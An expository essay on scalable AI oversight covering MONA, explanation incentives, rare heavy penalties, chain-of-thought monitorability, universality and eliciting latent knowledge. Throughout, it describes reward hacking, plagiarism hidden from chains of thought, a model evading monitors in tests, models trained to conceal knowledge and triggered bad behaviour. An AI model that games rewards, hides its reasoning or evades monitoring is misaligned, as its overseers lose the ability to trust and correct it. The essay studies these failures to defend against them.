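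Farquhar and colleagues order the ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The most cautious H approves a step only if it would help H finish the task in H's own way. This is very restrictive because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have carried out. The researchers generally prefer an H that predicts how useful the step will be given that A will continue, without seeing what A does next. At the other extreme, H watches the whole episode and passes the final reward back to each step, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

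### What MONA gives up

MONA agents can do better than their overseer. Suppose the approval for a step is exactly the reward that H would go on to earn if it took over after that step. If H would earn 0.6 by choosing the next move itself, and would earn 0.7 by taking over after a different move, A learns the different move. A can improve on H in the same way at each later step, so its total reward from any position is at least as high as H's, whereas a perfect imitator would only match H.

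But A won't learn a strategy whose value appears only after many steps that H can't follow. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Go this would be only a disadvantage, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is imperfect, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward, and the overseer often can't tell which.

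Developers can recover some performance by lengthening the horizon, but this also makes longer tricks worth learning. In a version of the grid where A needed three boxes to block the camera instead of one, it started cheating only at a longer horizon. Outside a toy example, nobody knows how many steps the shortest trick takes. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still usually notice reward hacking and correct it.

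MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming environment, A can still write code that looks for the expected tests and prints their answers. Copying a picture is a single step too, so MONA wouldn't prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step small enough for H to judge accurately. H still has to know whatever A knows about the quality of each step.

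### Replacing perfect approval with learned approval

The approval in the grid came from a perfect source. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried using approval learned from examples instead. He first checked the data that the original researchers had released for neural-network agents. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

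Heath then trained two simple classifiers on sample episodes, one to predict whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it would lead to cheating. Each step's approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained on this approval never cheated, but it did what Heath wanted in only 11.9% of cases and mostly failed at the task. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He also ran most settings only once and trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

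## Can the agent be trained to show what it knows?

If H gives low ratings whenever it is in doubt, it penalises good work along with bad, so it would be better to give H the facts it lacks. Sometimes this is easy. Suppose A has to write an original essay and can draw on a library of a million books. H needs to check for plagiarism but has no time to compare the essay with every book. If A has to request each book it wants to read, the operators can log the requests, and H needs to check only the books A opened, which might number 20.

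A neural network's internal workings can also provide such a log. Most language models use *attention*, which gives each input item a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a mixture of the items in those proportions. If the operators show H every item with a weight above 1%, H gets fewer than 100 items at each step. The log is imperfect because A could spread its attention thinly over many items, and because later layers attend to mixtures made by earlier ones. A network that can attend to only a few items at a time is easier to follow. Once H's ratings depend on the log, A may learn to open thousands of books it doesn't need, so H has to limit the number.

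The hard case is an A that read the book during earlier training and can reproduce it from memory. A doesn't need to look the book up, so there is no request to log, and what it learned from the book is spread over billions of parameters and mixed with what it learned from everything else. Only A might be able to name the book, so H could ask A for its sources and reward it for answering.

### Paying for explanations

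Let A produce an explanation z along with its action y. For the essay, z is a second copy with a note beside each borrowed passage naming its source. Christiano considered training A to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y,z)+\lambda\, I(y,z)\,]$$

where r is H's rating after reading both, I measures how much z tells H about y that H couldn't have found out alone, and λ is the weight on being informative.

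Suppose an original essay is worth 0.6, and H rates it correctly. A could instead copy ten passages from obscure books. Each copied passage raises the rating by 0.02 if H doesn't know about it and lowers it by 0.04 if H does. Let I be the number of copied passages that H learns about from the notes.

| A's essay | Rating | Borrowings disclosed | Total with λ = 0.02 | Total with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
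| original | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ten lifted passages, no notes | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ten lifted passages, all noted | 0.20 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The original essay never scores highest, whatever the value of λ. Below λ = 0.06, A plagiarises and leaves out the notes. Above that value, the reward for a note exceeds the rating A loses by including it, so A plagiarises as much as it can in order to have more to confess.

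A small λ is still useful for facts that don't hurt A. An agent that repairs the payment software will list the tests it ran if doing so earns it any reward. The objective fails for damaging facts, which H needs most.

We could try to stop A from borrowing more just to have more to disclose by rewarding the *share* of borrowings it discloses. An original essay has nothing to disclose and would get the full reward. The totals would then be 0.6 + λ for the original, 0.8 for silent plagiarism and 0.2 + λ for annotated plagiarism, so the original would win for any λ above 0.2. But H can't compute the share, because it can't tell an original essay from silent plagiarism.

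### Training the two parts separately

The trouble comes from using one total to reward both the essay and the notes. If A writes y first and then z, its policy is π(y) π(z | y), and the update from the first section (leaving out the baseline) becomes the average of

$$(r+\lambda I)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y)+\nabla\log\pi(z\mid y)\big).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms:

- r ∇log π(y) teaches A to write essays that H rates highly.
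- λI ∇log π(z | y) teaches A to explain its essays fully.
- λI ∇log π(y) teaches A to write essays with a lot to confess.
- r ∇log π(z | y) teaches A to leave out whatever lowers the rating.

We only want the first two, so we could try deleting the others. In the example, A would then learn to note every lifted passage, since the rating would no longer affect the notes. Plagiarised essays would get 0.2 and original ones 0.6, so A would learn to write original essays. MONA similarly stops later rewards from affecting earlier steps.

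Christiano doubted that this would work. The remaining terms aren't the gradient of any single quantity, so training is no longer a search for the policy that does best on some measure. It is more like a game between an essay writer and an annotator who share parameters but have conflicting interests. The essay writer gains whenever the annotator misses a lifted passage. With the numbers above, the essay writer does better by plagiarising if the notes catch fewer than a third of the lifted passages, so training will push it towards sources that the annotator can't identify.

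Using two separate networks would stop an update to one from changing the other. But the annotator would then lack the essay writer's memories, which are the reason H wanted an explanation from A.

### Explanations that H can use again

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders proposed letting H learn from explanations. H rates each action before reading its explanation, but can use what it learned from explanations in earlier episodes. H also rewards only information that is new to H.

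The first time A uses a particular plagiarism trick, H rates the essay 0.8 and gives A extra reward for explaining the trick. The explanation can't lower the essay's rating, because H has already given it. If A tries the trick again, H recognises it, rates the essay 0.2 and gives no reward for the explanation, so A does better with an original essay. Each essay is a separate episode, and A is trained only on the reward from that episode, so it has no reason to keep a trick secret for later. Software companies do something similar when they pay outsiders to report security holes.

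For this to work, an explanation has to tell H about more than the current essay. If A reveals only that a passage comes from a particular book, that helps H with one of a million possible books, and A could reveal the other 999,999 one at a time. Learning that A translates passages from out-of-print foreign books would be far more useful to H. H could then check such books more carefully, or look for signs of this copying in the record of A's computation.

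Some tricks may have no explanation that H can reuse. In the oracle model, if A reveals which z produced one answer, H still can't recognise the answers produced by the other 2⁸⁰ − 1 strings. Saunders listed this among his caveats. He also pointed out that A gets a high reward for each kind of explanation only once, which makes explaining hard to learn, since reinforcement learning depends on repetition. And A may be able to use a trick long before it can explain it. Until it can explain the trick, A goes on deceiving H, and H can't find out. If every trick can eventually be explained, A ends up behaving well, but H can't tell how long that will take.

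### Rare but heavy penalties

Saunders's other proposal, described in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, doesn't need A to explain anything. It requires only that H have a test with some chance, however small, of exposing a forbidden action. H then makes the penalty large enough to compensate for how rarely the test succeeds. Saunders took the principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must be larger the less certain it is.

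Let g be what A gains by cheating, p the chance of detection and P the penalty. Cheating changes A's average reward by

$$g-pP,$$

which is negative if P is larger than g/p. Suppose H picks 1,000 of the million books at random and compares the essay with those. If A has plagiarised from one book, H will catch it one time in 1,000. With a gain of 0.5, the penalty must exceed 500.

In theory, this works even in the oracle model, where H had almost no chance of catching the shortcut. H could pick one of the 2⁸⁰ strings z at random, make a single query and compare the result with A's answer. A penalty larger than 2⁸⁰ would then make the shortcut leave A worse off on average.

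The argument relies on A working out the average penalty for itself. A human tax evader can read about a fine and be deterred without paying one, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to experience the penalty. If p is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that A could plagiarise 1,000 essays without being caught. Until H catches A, every plagiarised essay earns an extra 0.5, and training makes plagiarism more common. If H sets the penalty at 1,000, A loses an average of 0.5 per plagiarised essay, but the results vary so much that A would need about 16,000 plagiarised essays to measure this average with a standard error of 0.25. In the oracle model, A would never learn about the penalty.

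Some training algorithms also remove most of the effect of a large penalty. GRPO takes the difference between each attempt's reward and its group's average, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, one attempt can't be more than about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, so a penalty of 5 million has almost the same effect as one of 500. Increasing the penalty therefore no longer makes up for a low chance of detection.

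False accusations also reduce the reward for honest work. If the penalty is 1,000 and H wrongly finds plagiarism in one out of every 10,000 honest essays, the average reward for honest work falls by 0.1. Saunders considered a general version of the test in which H reads a random string of text as advice about how A might be cheating. Most strings would be gibberish, but he warned that some might persuade H that a harmless action was forbidden.

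Penalties also affect an A that wants to avoid plagiarism but can't be sure that it has. Saunders imagined it choosing between an essay on Shakespeare and one on an obscure blog post. So much has been written about Shakespeare that A could easily repeat several books by accident. Say the Shakespeare essay would get a rating of 0.9 but has a 20% chance of resembling five books in the library. The essay on the blog post would get 0.5 and has a 5% chance of resembling one. Each similar book adds about 1 in 1,000 to the chance of detection. With a fixed penalty of 1,000, A's average rewards are

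$$0.9-0.2\times 5=-0.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5-0.05\times 1=0.45,$$

so A writes about the blog post. A fixed penalty also encourages A to choose actions that would be hard to detect if they did turn out to be forbidden.

Saunders proposed fixing this by dividing the penalty by the actual chance of detection in each case. If H catches an essay that resembles five books, the penalty is 200 instead of 1,000. The average penalty then equals the probability that the essay is forbidden, and the totals are 0.7 for Shakespeare and 0.45 for the blog post. However, H would need to know the chance of detection exactly, which Saunders called unrealistic. If H uses an estimate that is certain to be too low, the penalty still deters known plagiarism, but A will be more cautious than it should be.

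### When does it pay to give reasons?

Economists study similar problems in mechanism design, where they look for payments that will lead people to report honestly what they know. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to explanations. In its model, experts give a supervisor their probabilities for an event, such as a law passing, one after another. Each expert sees all the earlier reports and can add a rationale at a cost c. Once the outcome is known, each expert is paid for how much its report improved the supervisor's forecast.

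The supervisor wants rationales because the experts' evidence overlaps. If two experts are both confident because they read the same newspaper, the supervisor shouldn't count the newspaper twice. If the experts share half of their evidence, then in the model two bare probabilities are worth 1.33 times as much evidence as one on average, while two probabilities with rationales are worth 1.5 times as much.

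In the model, everyone has the same prior. Each expert's evidence is a normally distributed number whose mean depends on the true answer, and any two experts share a fixed fraction of their evidence. Each expert adds information that is independent of the earlier reports, and the amount added shrinks at a fixed rate as more experts report. The supervisor has no evidence of its own.

Under these assumptions, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that an expert never gains by giving a rationale if doing so has any cost c and the supervisor reports what it believes. An honest expert has already combined its own evidence with the earlier reports, so the supervisor adopts its probability with or without the rationale. The payment is the same either way, so even an expert with nothing to hide saves c by leaving the rationale out.

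Their main theorem gives a way out. Suppose the supervisor commits in advance to ignoring any report without a rationale, and the payment is large enough that an expert's average reward for an honest report exceeds c. Then there is an equilibrium in which every expert gives its true probability and its true reasons, meaning that no one gains by behaving differently while the others behave this way. The experts' scores use logarithms. Moving the supervisor from 0.5 to 0.8, when 0.8 is the right probability given the evidence, earns on average

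$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}=0.193.$$

If a rationale costs the expert 0.05, it gets 0.193 without one and 0.143 with one. After the supervisor's commitment, the expert gets 0 without a rationale and still gets 0.143 with one, so it explains itself. If a rationale cost 0.3, the payments would have to be more than 1.56 times as large for the expert to provide one.

Honest reporting is a weaker equilibrium for reasons than for probabilities. An expert loses money by misreporting its probability, but it would be paid the same for any reasons that support the probability it reports. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying experts based on the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts, which will be less accurate if the reasons are false.

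H could make the same commitment and give zero to any essay without notes. A would then no longer leave out notes from laziness, but it could attach a plausible list of influences that omits the book it copied. In the theorem, the expert gains nothing by giving a false rationale instead of a true one, whereas an A that has plagiarised strictly prefers the false one. The experts' payments also depend on the outcome, but H often never learns how original an essay was. Srinivasan and colleagues sketch a version for such cases, in which the supervisor's final belief replaces the outcome.

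### When the report also decides the reward

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent whose report affects its reward in two ways, much as z does in the objective with λ. The agent privately knows the probability p that an action will succeed, and reports a probability s. A scoring rule pays it for accuracy after the outcome, and the overseer uses the same report to decide whether to let the agent act. The agent values approval for its own sake. With the simplest scoring rule, it maximises

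$$-\,(s-p)^2+v\,q(s),$$

where q(s) is the chance of approval after a report of s, and v is the value of approval compared with accuracy.

The impossibility theorem assumes that the scoring rule is smooth and rewards only the truth, and that the chance of approval, q, also changes smoothly with the report. It applies if, for some range of p, an honest report doesn't get the best possible chance of approval and a slightly different report would change that chance. It also requires that q is not a straight line over this range. Under these conditions, no way of reporting is both honest for almost every p and best for the agent, because a small exaggeration barely reduces the accuracy score. If approval is worth v = 0.09 and q rises by 0.01 for every 0.01 added to the report, exaggerating by 0.01 loses 0.0001 in accuracy and gains 0.0009 from approval.

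An overseer could correct for this if every agent exaggerated by the same amount. With this scoring rule, that happens when q is a straight line and the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1. But Lovén and Tarkoma also prove that a straight line is never the best rule for the overseer if p can fall on either side of the overseer's break-even point and v is not too large. The overseer wants to approve every action above the break-even point and none below it, which a straight line can't do.

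Their third result is more encouraging. Under the same limit on v, the overseer can get every decision right by setting the bar for approval higher than the break-even point. Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with p of at least 0.4, and v is again 0.09. The bar should be at 0.7, because an agent with p = 0.4 would have to exaggerate by 0.3 to reach it, and would lose exactly 0.3² = 0.09 by doing so. An agent with p = 0.35 would lose 0.1225 by claiming 0.7, so it tells the truth and is turned down. An agent with p = 0.45 loses only 0.0625, so it claims 0.7 and gets approval. The overseer makes the right decisions even though every agent with p between 0.4 and 0.7 falsely reports 0.7. Instead of a sharp cut-off, the chance of approval could rise steadily from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at 0.7, but Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no gentler slope would sort the agents perfectly.

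So H may not need honest reports if it can predict how A will distort them. To do that, it has to know v. If approval were worth 0.16 to the agent, the bar at 0.7 would let through every action with p above 0.3. If v is above 0.36 in the example, even the highest possible bar fails, because an agent at the break-even point would still gain by claiming to be certain. H also needs to observe whether the action succeeded to score the report. And an explanation is much richer than a single number, so a bar on one scale can't undo every way A might shape it.

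### Chains of thought

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the *chain of thought*, is an explanation that A produces anyway, because working through a hard problem in writing helps A to solve it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading it as potentially far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. If A plans in writing to lift a passage from an obscure book, H can simply read the plan. (If A recalls the passage without needing to reason about it, the chain may contain nothing useful.)

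If H reads the chain when it rates the essay, A gains by leaving out whatever lowers the rating, as it does when λ is small. The formula at the end of the section on imitation shows what might happen. Suppose that before training A writes an original essay 90% of the time, plagiarises and mentions this in its chain 9% of the time, and plagiarises without mentioning it 1% of the time. As before, H gives 0.6 to original essays, 0.8 to undetected plagiarism and 0.2 to plagiarism it knows about. With β = 0.1, training leads to the following.

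| | Original | Plagiarised, mentioned in the chain | Plagiarised, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After training, H doesn't see the chain | 54.9% | 40.6% | 4.5% |
| After training, H sees the chain | 92.3% | 0.2% | 7.6% |

Showing H the chain reduces plagiarism from 45% to about 8%, but almost all the plagiarism that remains is now invisible to anyone who reads the chain. With stronger training (β = 0.05), A would plagiarise without mentioning it 38% of the time. If H doesn't see the chain, A plagiarises far more often, but a separate monitor that reads the chains can detect nine cases out of ten, and the developers can then repair the test that A was exploiting.

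OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, contains early guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include a rule that automated graders should not be able to see a model's chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen the chains of thought in some of the training of its recent models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which gave the company less reason to worry about these incidents. OpenAI still expects that enough training of this kind would make chains of thought less revealing.

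Training still shapes the chain when it is hidden. The algorithm reinforces every chain that leads to a well-rated essay, so A learns to write chains that are useful to it, though not chains that please H. Developers can also accidentally reintroduce pressure for chains to look innocent by discarding each version of a model whose chains look suspicious and keeping the others.

The rule is awkward for direct supervision because H is supposed to know everything relevant that A knows when H gives its ratings, and the chain of thought is often the best record of what A was thinking. A developer can hide the chain from H to keep it useful for catching bad behaviour, but H's ratings will then be less well informed.

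Chains of thought may also become less useful for other reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports lower monitorability than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability substantial. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that instructed it to do so.

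These results don't establish that grading the chains caused the decline, since monitorability may also depend on the training data and the size of the model. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flags depended partly on reading the chains, Astra may have drawn fewer of them partly because its chains reveal less. OpenAI still aims to keep its models' chains of thought informative, but concluded that it also needs to be able to audit a model without relying on them.

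## What would make an overseer know everything the agent knows?

Explanations, logs and chains of thought each give H some of what A knows, but none guarantees that H knows everything relevant. Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, tried to define such a guarantee precisely. Roughly, an overseer is *universal* for a class of computations if we would trust it over any computation in the class, whatever else we learned about the two. Christiano called the definition preliminary and expected better ones to replace it.

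### What does a program believe?

To compare what H and A know, we have to say what each believes. We can ask H questions in English and take the answers at face value. This doesn't work for A, which may have learned to leave things out. Christiano therefore allows any reasonable way of inferring beliefs from a computation, which he calls *ascribing* beliefs to it. If we assume that a chess program is trying to win, its moves show which positions it believes are good. If a program prints 1 when given 113,327, and would have printed 0 if that number were not prime, we can say it knows that 113,327 is prime. (Christiano wasn't sure that anyone could make "if that number were not prime" precise.) Similarly, if A would have produced a different picture had a certain painting been different, A knows about that painting, whether or not it would mention it.

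A method of ascribing beliefs to A is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard work of finding the answers itself. A program that answers "yes" to everything will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it did nothing to find this out. Christiano had no precise rule for excluding such cases and relied on examples. He also didn't choose between the reasonable methods, so H has to do better than the beliefs that any of them would ascribe to A.

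### Epistemic dominance

We might say that H is better informed than A if H's estimate of every quantity is closer to the truth. No overseer could manage this, because true information sometimes misleads. Dark clouds should raise a forecaster's estimate of rain even on a day that stays dry. Christiano instead defined the relation from the point of view of a third party, which here is us. Write E for our expectations, $E_H$ for H's and $E_A$ for beliefs ascribed to A. Then H *epistemically dominates* A if

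$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,X\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}_H,\mathbb{E}_A)\,]=\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}_H[X]\;\big|\;\Phi(\mathbb{E}_H,\mathbb{E}_A)\,\big]$$

for every bounded quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. For example, if we learned that H gives some event a probability of 0.2 and A gives it 0.9, our own answer would be 0.2. This is the philosophers' Reflection principle with an extra demand, that hearing A's opinion as well must not change our minds.

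If the overseer H knows only its own check, it is far more accurate than the agent A but doesn't dominate A, because learning of A's favourable hunch would raise our estimate from H's 0.9 to 0.955. If H also knows about the hunch, its estimate is already 0.955 and A's opinion adds nothing.

Dominance depends on who "we" are, because H can't dominate from our point of view if we know something relevant that it doesn't. Christiano might trust a debate he judged himself, but he wouldn't trust one judged by Alice unless he thought Alice knew everything he knew. A commenter pointed out that even a random number you have just thought of would count against H. Christiano thought this dependence came from how he had set up the definition. He hoped a theory of justified belief would eventually remove it, though philosophers have long worked on that problem without producing what he needs.

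### Two versions of universality

No single overseer can dominate every computation, because some are always more sophisticated than it is. H therefore has to become more sophisticated as the system it oversees does. In the *idealised* version, one H must dominate every computation up to a certain complexity without looking inside any of them. In the *practical* version, H must dominate only the particular computation it is overseeing, such as A's training run, and may look inside it. In both versions, Christiano wants H to need only slightly more computing power than A.

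In the idealised version, Christiano assumes perfect optimisation, so H receives the most informative advice possible. In the oracle model, H would otherwise have to check 2⁸⁰ strings, but the best advice is the string z behind A's answer, which H can confirm with a single query. If even the best advice contains no such z, H can conclude that A's answer is honest. The idealised version therefore tests whether H could use good advice if it had it. In the practical version, H has to get the advice by looking inside A, which has already found z. Christiano didn't expect any practical overseer to be universal unless its idealised counterpart was.

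### The deference argument

Suppose we had a universal overseer and trained A on its ratings. The argument that A would then choose well has three premises:

1. H's rating is its honest expectation, so $r(a)=\mathbb{E}_H[U(a)]$.
2. Given two actions, A picks the one with the higher rating.
3. H epistemically dominates A from our point of view, which means that we trust H over A and over ourselves.

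Now let A choose $a_1$ over $a_2$. By the second premise $a_1$ has the higher rating, and by the first H expects it to be better. Let X be $U(a_1)-U(a_2)$, which is bounded because U lies between 0 and 1, and let Φ be the fact that H ranks $a_1$ above $a_2$. The third premise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,U(a_1)-U(a_2)\mid\Phi\,]=\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}_H[U(a_1)-U(a_2)]\;\big|\;\Phi\,\big]>0,$$

so we must also believe that $a_1$ is better. Rohin Shah, who found much of the work on universality hard to assess, said this was the application he believed the most.

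The first premise fails when a reward model supplies most of the ratings, which will happen if H's ratings take a lot of resources to collect. We may trust H completely and still have no reason to trust a model that predicts H's ratings. The second premise fails if A never found the better action during training, or if A is in a situation unlike any it met in training.

The copied picture violates only the third premise. H's ratings are honest and A picks the higher-rated picture, but if we learned which painting A had copied, we would prefer the plain but original picture. H also has to know what we know. Suppose a developer has heard that the shop will change banks next month, but H hasn't and prefers a repair that works only with the old bank. The developer will think A chose badly, even though A knew nothing that H didn't.

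The conclusion is about what we should believe, so $a_1$ may still turn out worse. If A proposes a computer with a working backdoor, a universal H will know about it. But A might also act on an assumption that H considers silly and that happens to be true. Christiano accepted this. He argued that people worry about AI because they have reasons to expect something bad, so a technique that removes those reasons has dealt with the problem that motivated it, even if bad luck remains possible.

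### Where a universal overseer might come from

Christiano hoped to build H by *amplification*, in which a person works with many copies of the current agent. The person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to the copies and combines their answers. The team then oversees the next agent.

If the current agent can compare an essay with one book in the library of a million, a person with 100 copies of the agent can check 100 books. If training produces a new agent that matches this team, 100 copies of the new agent can check 10,000 books, and one more round brings the total to a million. But each round has to train one agent to do the work of a hundred. An agent might manage this by learning which books are worth opening. The oracle model has no such pattern to learn, so the rounds would stop helping.

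More work also doesn't guarantee that H will find the patterns that training has built into A. Christiano examined this problem for programs chosen only for predicting past data well. H can't ignore what such a program believes, because its record gives us good reason to believe the same.

The easiest case is a program that reasons from readable rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". Suppose H initially gives this rule a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, and that a real rule would be right 90% of the time and a spurious one half the time. If the rule was right in 27 of 30 past cases, that result is about 62,000 times as likely if the rule is real than if it is spurious. H should then be about 98% sure that the rule is real, and can follow the program's reasoning from it.

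A program that simulates every atom in a room is harder to follow. It may predict exactly what the people in the room will say without containing any statement like "Alice is annoyed", so H has to work out which patterns of atoms correspond to annoyance. In Christiano's most alien example, a program forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers subject to many constraints and reading off one entry. The other entries may encode accurate beliefs about the world, but H can't understand them without knowing what the rows stand for. H could look for an interpretation that explains both why the table obeys its constraints and why the forecasts are good. Christiano hoped this would not be much harder than finding the program, but admitted that the discussion was speculative. He worried less about methods that A reasons its way to, because an H that understands why A adopted a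 method can adopt it too.

*Towards formalizing universality* lists several candidate overseers, including amplified teams with tools for reading A's internal state, and debates in which two systems argue before a human judge. Christiano thought none of them would be universal without further ideas. Work on debate now has a more modest goal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses debate to make AI judges' ratings as accurate as possible during training. People design the rules and audit the results instead of rating outputs themselves.

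### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) approaches the same gap from A's side. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video they like best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there, and people can't tell the two kinds of video apart. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't have forecast the video. The problem is to train it to report such facts. A solution would fill the gap in direct supervision, because H could ask about anything relevant before giving its rating.

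The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. The developers train it on situations so simple that people are sure of the answers, and hope that it will stay honest in harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports whether it is in the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two give different answers only when the video would fool the person, which never happens in the training examples. H gains nothing from a human simulator, because H can already tell what it would conclude from the video.

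Mistakes in the training data favour the wrong reporter. If people label 1,000 answers and get 10 wrong, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990. With perfect labels they tie, and it isn't clear which one training would produce.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal if they could describe one plausible counterexample. They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards solving the problem or clearly understanding why it is hard. Finke and Bhatnagar still described it as a key problem in AI safety in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026).

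Much of the recent work tests methods on models that researchers have trained to hide something. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The methods that most helped an AI auditor guess the secret worked by writing the beginning of the model's response and letting the model continue. This is encouraging, although these secrets are easy to state in English, unlike the table of numbers in the stock-market example.

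Finke and Bhatnagar built a harder test, using models that look for security holes in software. The models withhold the solution when they judge that the overseer doesn't know it, but cooperate otherwise. Testing such a model only on questions whose answers H knows would therefore make it look honest. The models keep the ability they are hiding, and the strongest resists attempts to extract it much better than earlier models of this kind.

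*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use hidden knowledge by training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it which quality applies, and in deployment asking it to behave as an ideal evaluator would want. The model has to extrapolate from the evaluators used in training to an ideal one that wasn't, much as the reporter has to generalise from easy questions to hard ones.

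### Convincing but invalid arguments

An overseer can satisfy the definition of universality and still be wrong, because the definition depends only on whether we trust it. Suppose H searches for the most persuasive argument about an action and reports its conclusion. If the argument is invalid but would persuade us too, we will still defer to H. We wouldn't defer if we had foreseen the mistake, so the definition rules out only errors we can predict.

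Shah raised this problem and thought the intended answer was to restrict what the people inside H read to a small set of safe inputs. For example, an amplified team might exchange only short messages. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot of material at once, so the restriction makes H less well informed than we are. Christiano thought this might be acceptable. He suggested that if you would expect an AI system to produce good results without knowing much chemistry, you should be fairly happy with it, even though it might cause a disaster that a chemist would have seen coming.

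H could also check its own reasoning. Christiano proposed that a second team look for the best argument that something went wrong in the first team's reasoning, then decide whether to reject its answer. Suppose a team's reasoning goes badly wrong once in 1,000 times, and the checking team, which is five times as large, goes wrong once in 200. If three checking teams vote independently, at least two of them will go wrong only about once in 13,000 times. But this calculation assumes that the teams' errors are independent, and an argument that reliably fools one team will fool all three.

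### Flaws that nobody knew about

Universality protects us when A knows about a flaw, but Wei Dai pointed out that A can exploit a flaw without knowing about it. A could be thinking about something unrelated only because training rewarded those thoughts when they happened to make H overrate the result. H could then read all of A's thoughts and find no sign of an attack.

For example, suppose H rates a software repair 0.05 higher whenever its accompanying note contains a certain phrase, and neither A nor H is aware of this. Each rating also contains fresh random noise of about 0.1. After 400 repairs with the phrase and 400 without, the noise in the difference between the two averages is about 0.007, much smaller than the 0.05 bonus, so training will lead A to use the phrase more and more. A harmless phrase does no harm, but the same process would reinforce a bad habit that H overrates.

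Random noise in the rewards is easier to deal with. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects for it during training, and reports gains of up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming. Some wrong rewards may even help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) classify reward errors by which outputs become more probable during training, and conclude that some errors do no harm.

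Christiano answered Dai's problem by requiring H to dominate the whole training process, including the selection of A. In the example, H would study the record of past ratings, notice that the phrase raises them for no good reason, and stop rewarding it. Evan Hubinger gave another reason for this requirement. Suppose someone replaces a deceptive system with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. The table is just as dangerous, but it doesn't reason, so an H that looked only inside it would find no deception. H would have to examine the process that filled in the table.

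Hubinger also suggested repairing the damage by saving A regularly during training, so that H can find the last version it could still oversee and developers can retrain from there. With 100,000 saved versions, H would need to inspect about 17, halving the range each time. The plan relies on training being slow and continuous, so that a flaw doesn't appear all at once. Dai doubted that future methods would always work this way, since people sometimes see where a gradual improvement is heading and jump straight there. He also thought that a strong safety argument would need a list of every class of attack and a way to catch each one. Hubinger agreed, and said that how H should look for attacks was still a very open question.

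### Behaviour outside training

Even perfect ratings only determine which behaviour earns the most reward in training. Two agents can act identically in training and differently elsewhere, as the two reporters do. In an extreme case, an agent could behave well until it sees the two secret prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, and badly from then on. It would get excellent ratings until someone published the factors. Universality doesn't solve this, because H knows what A knows now, and A may not yet know anything about what it will do later.

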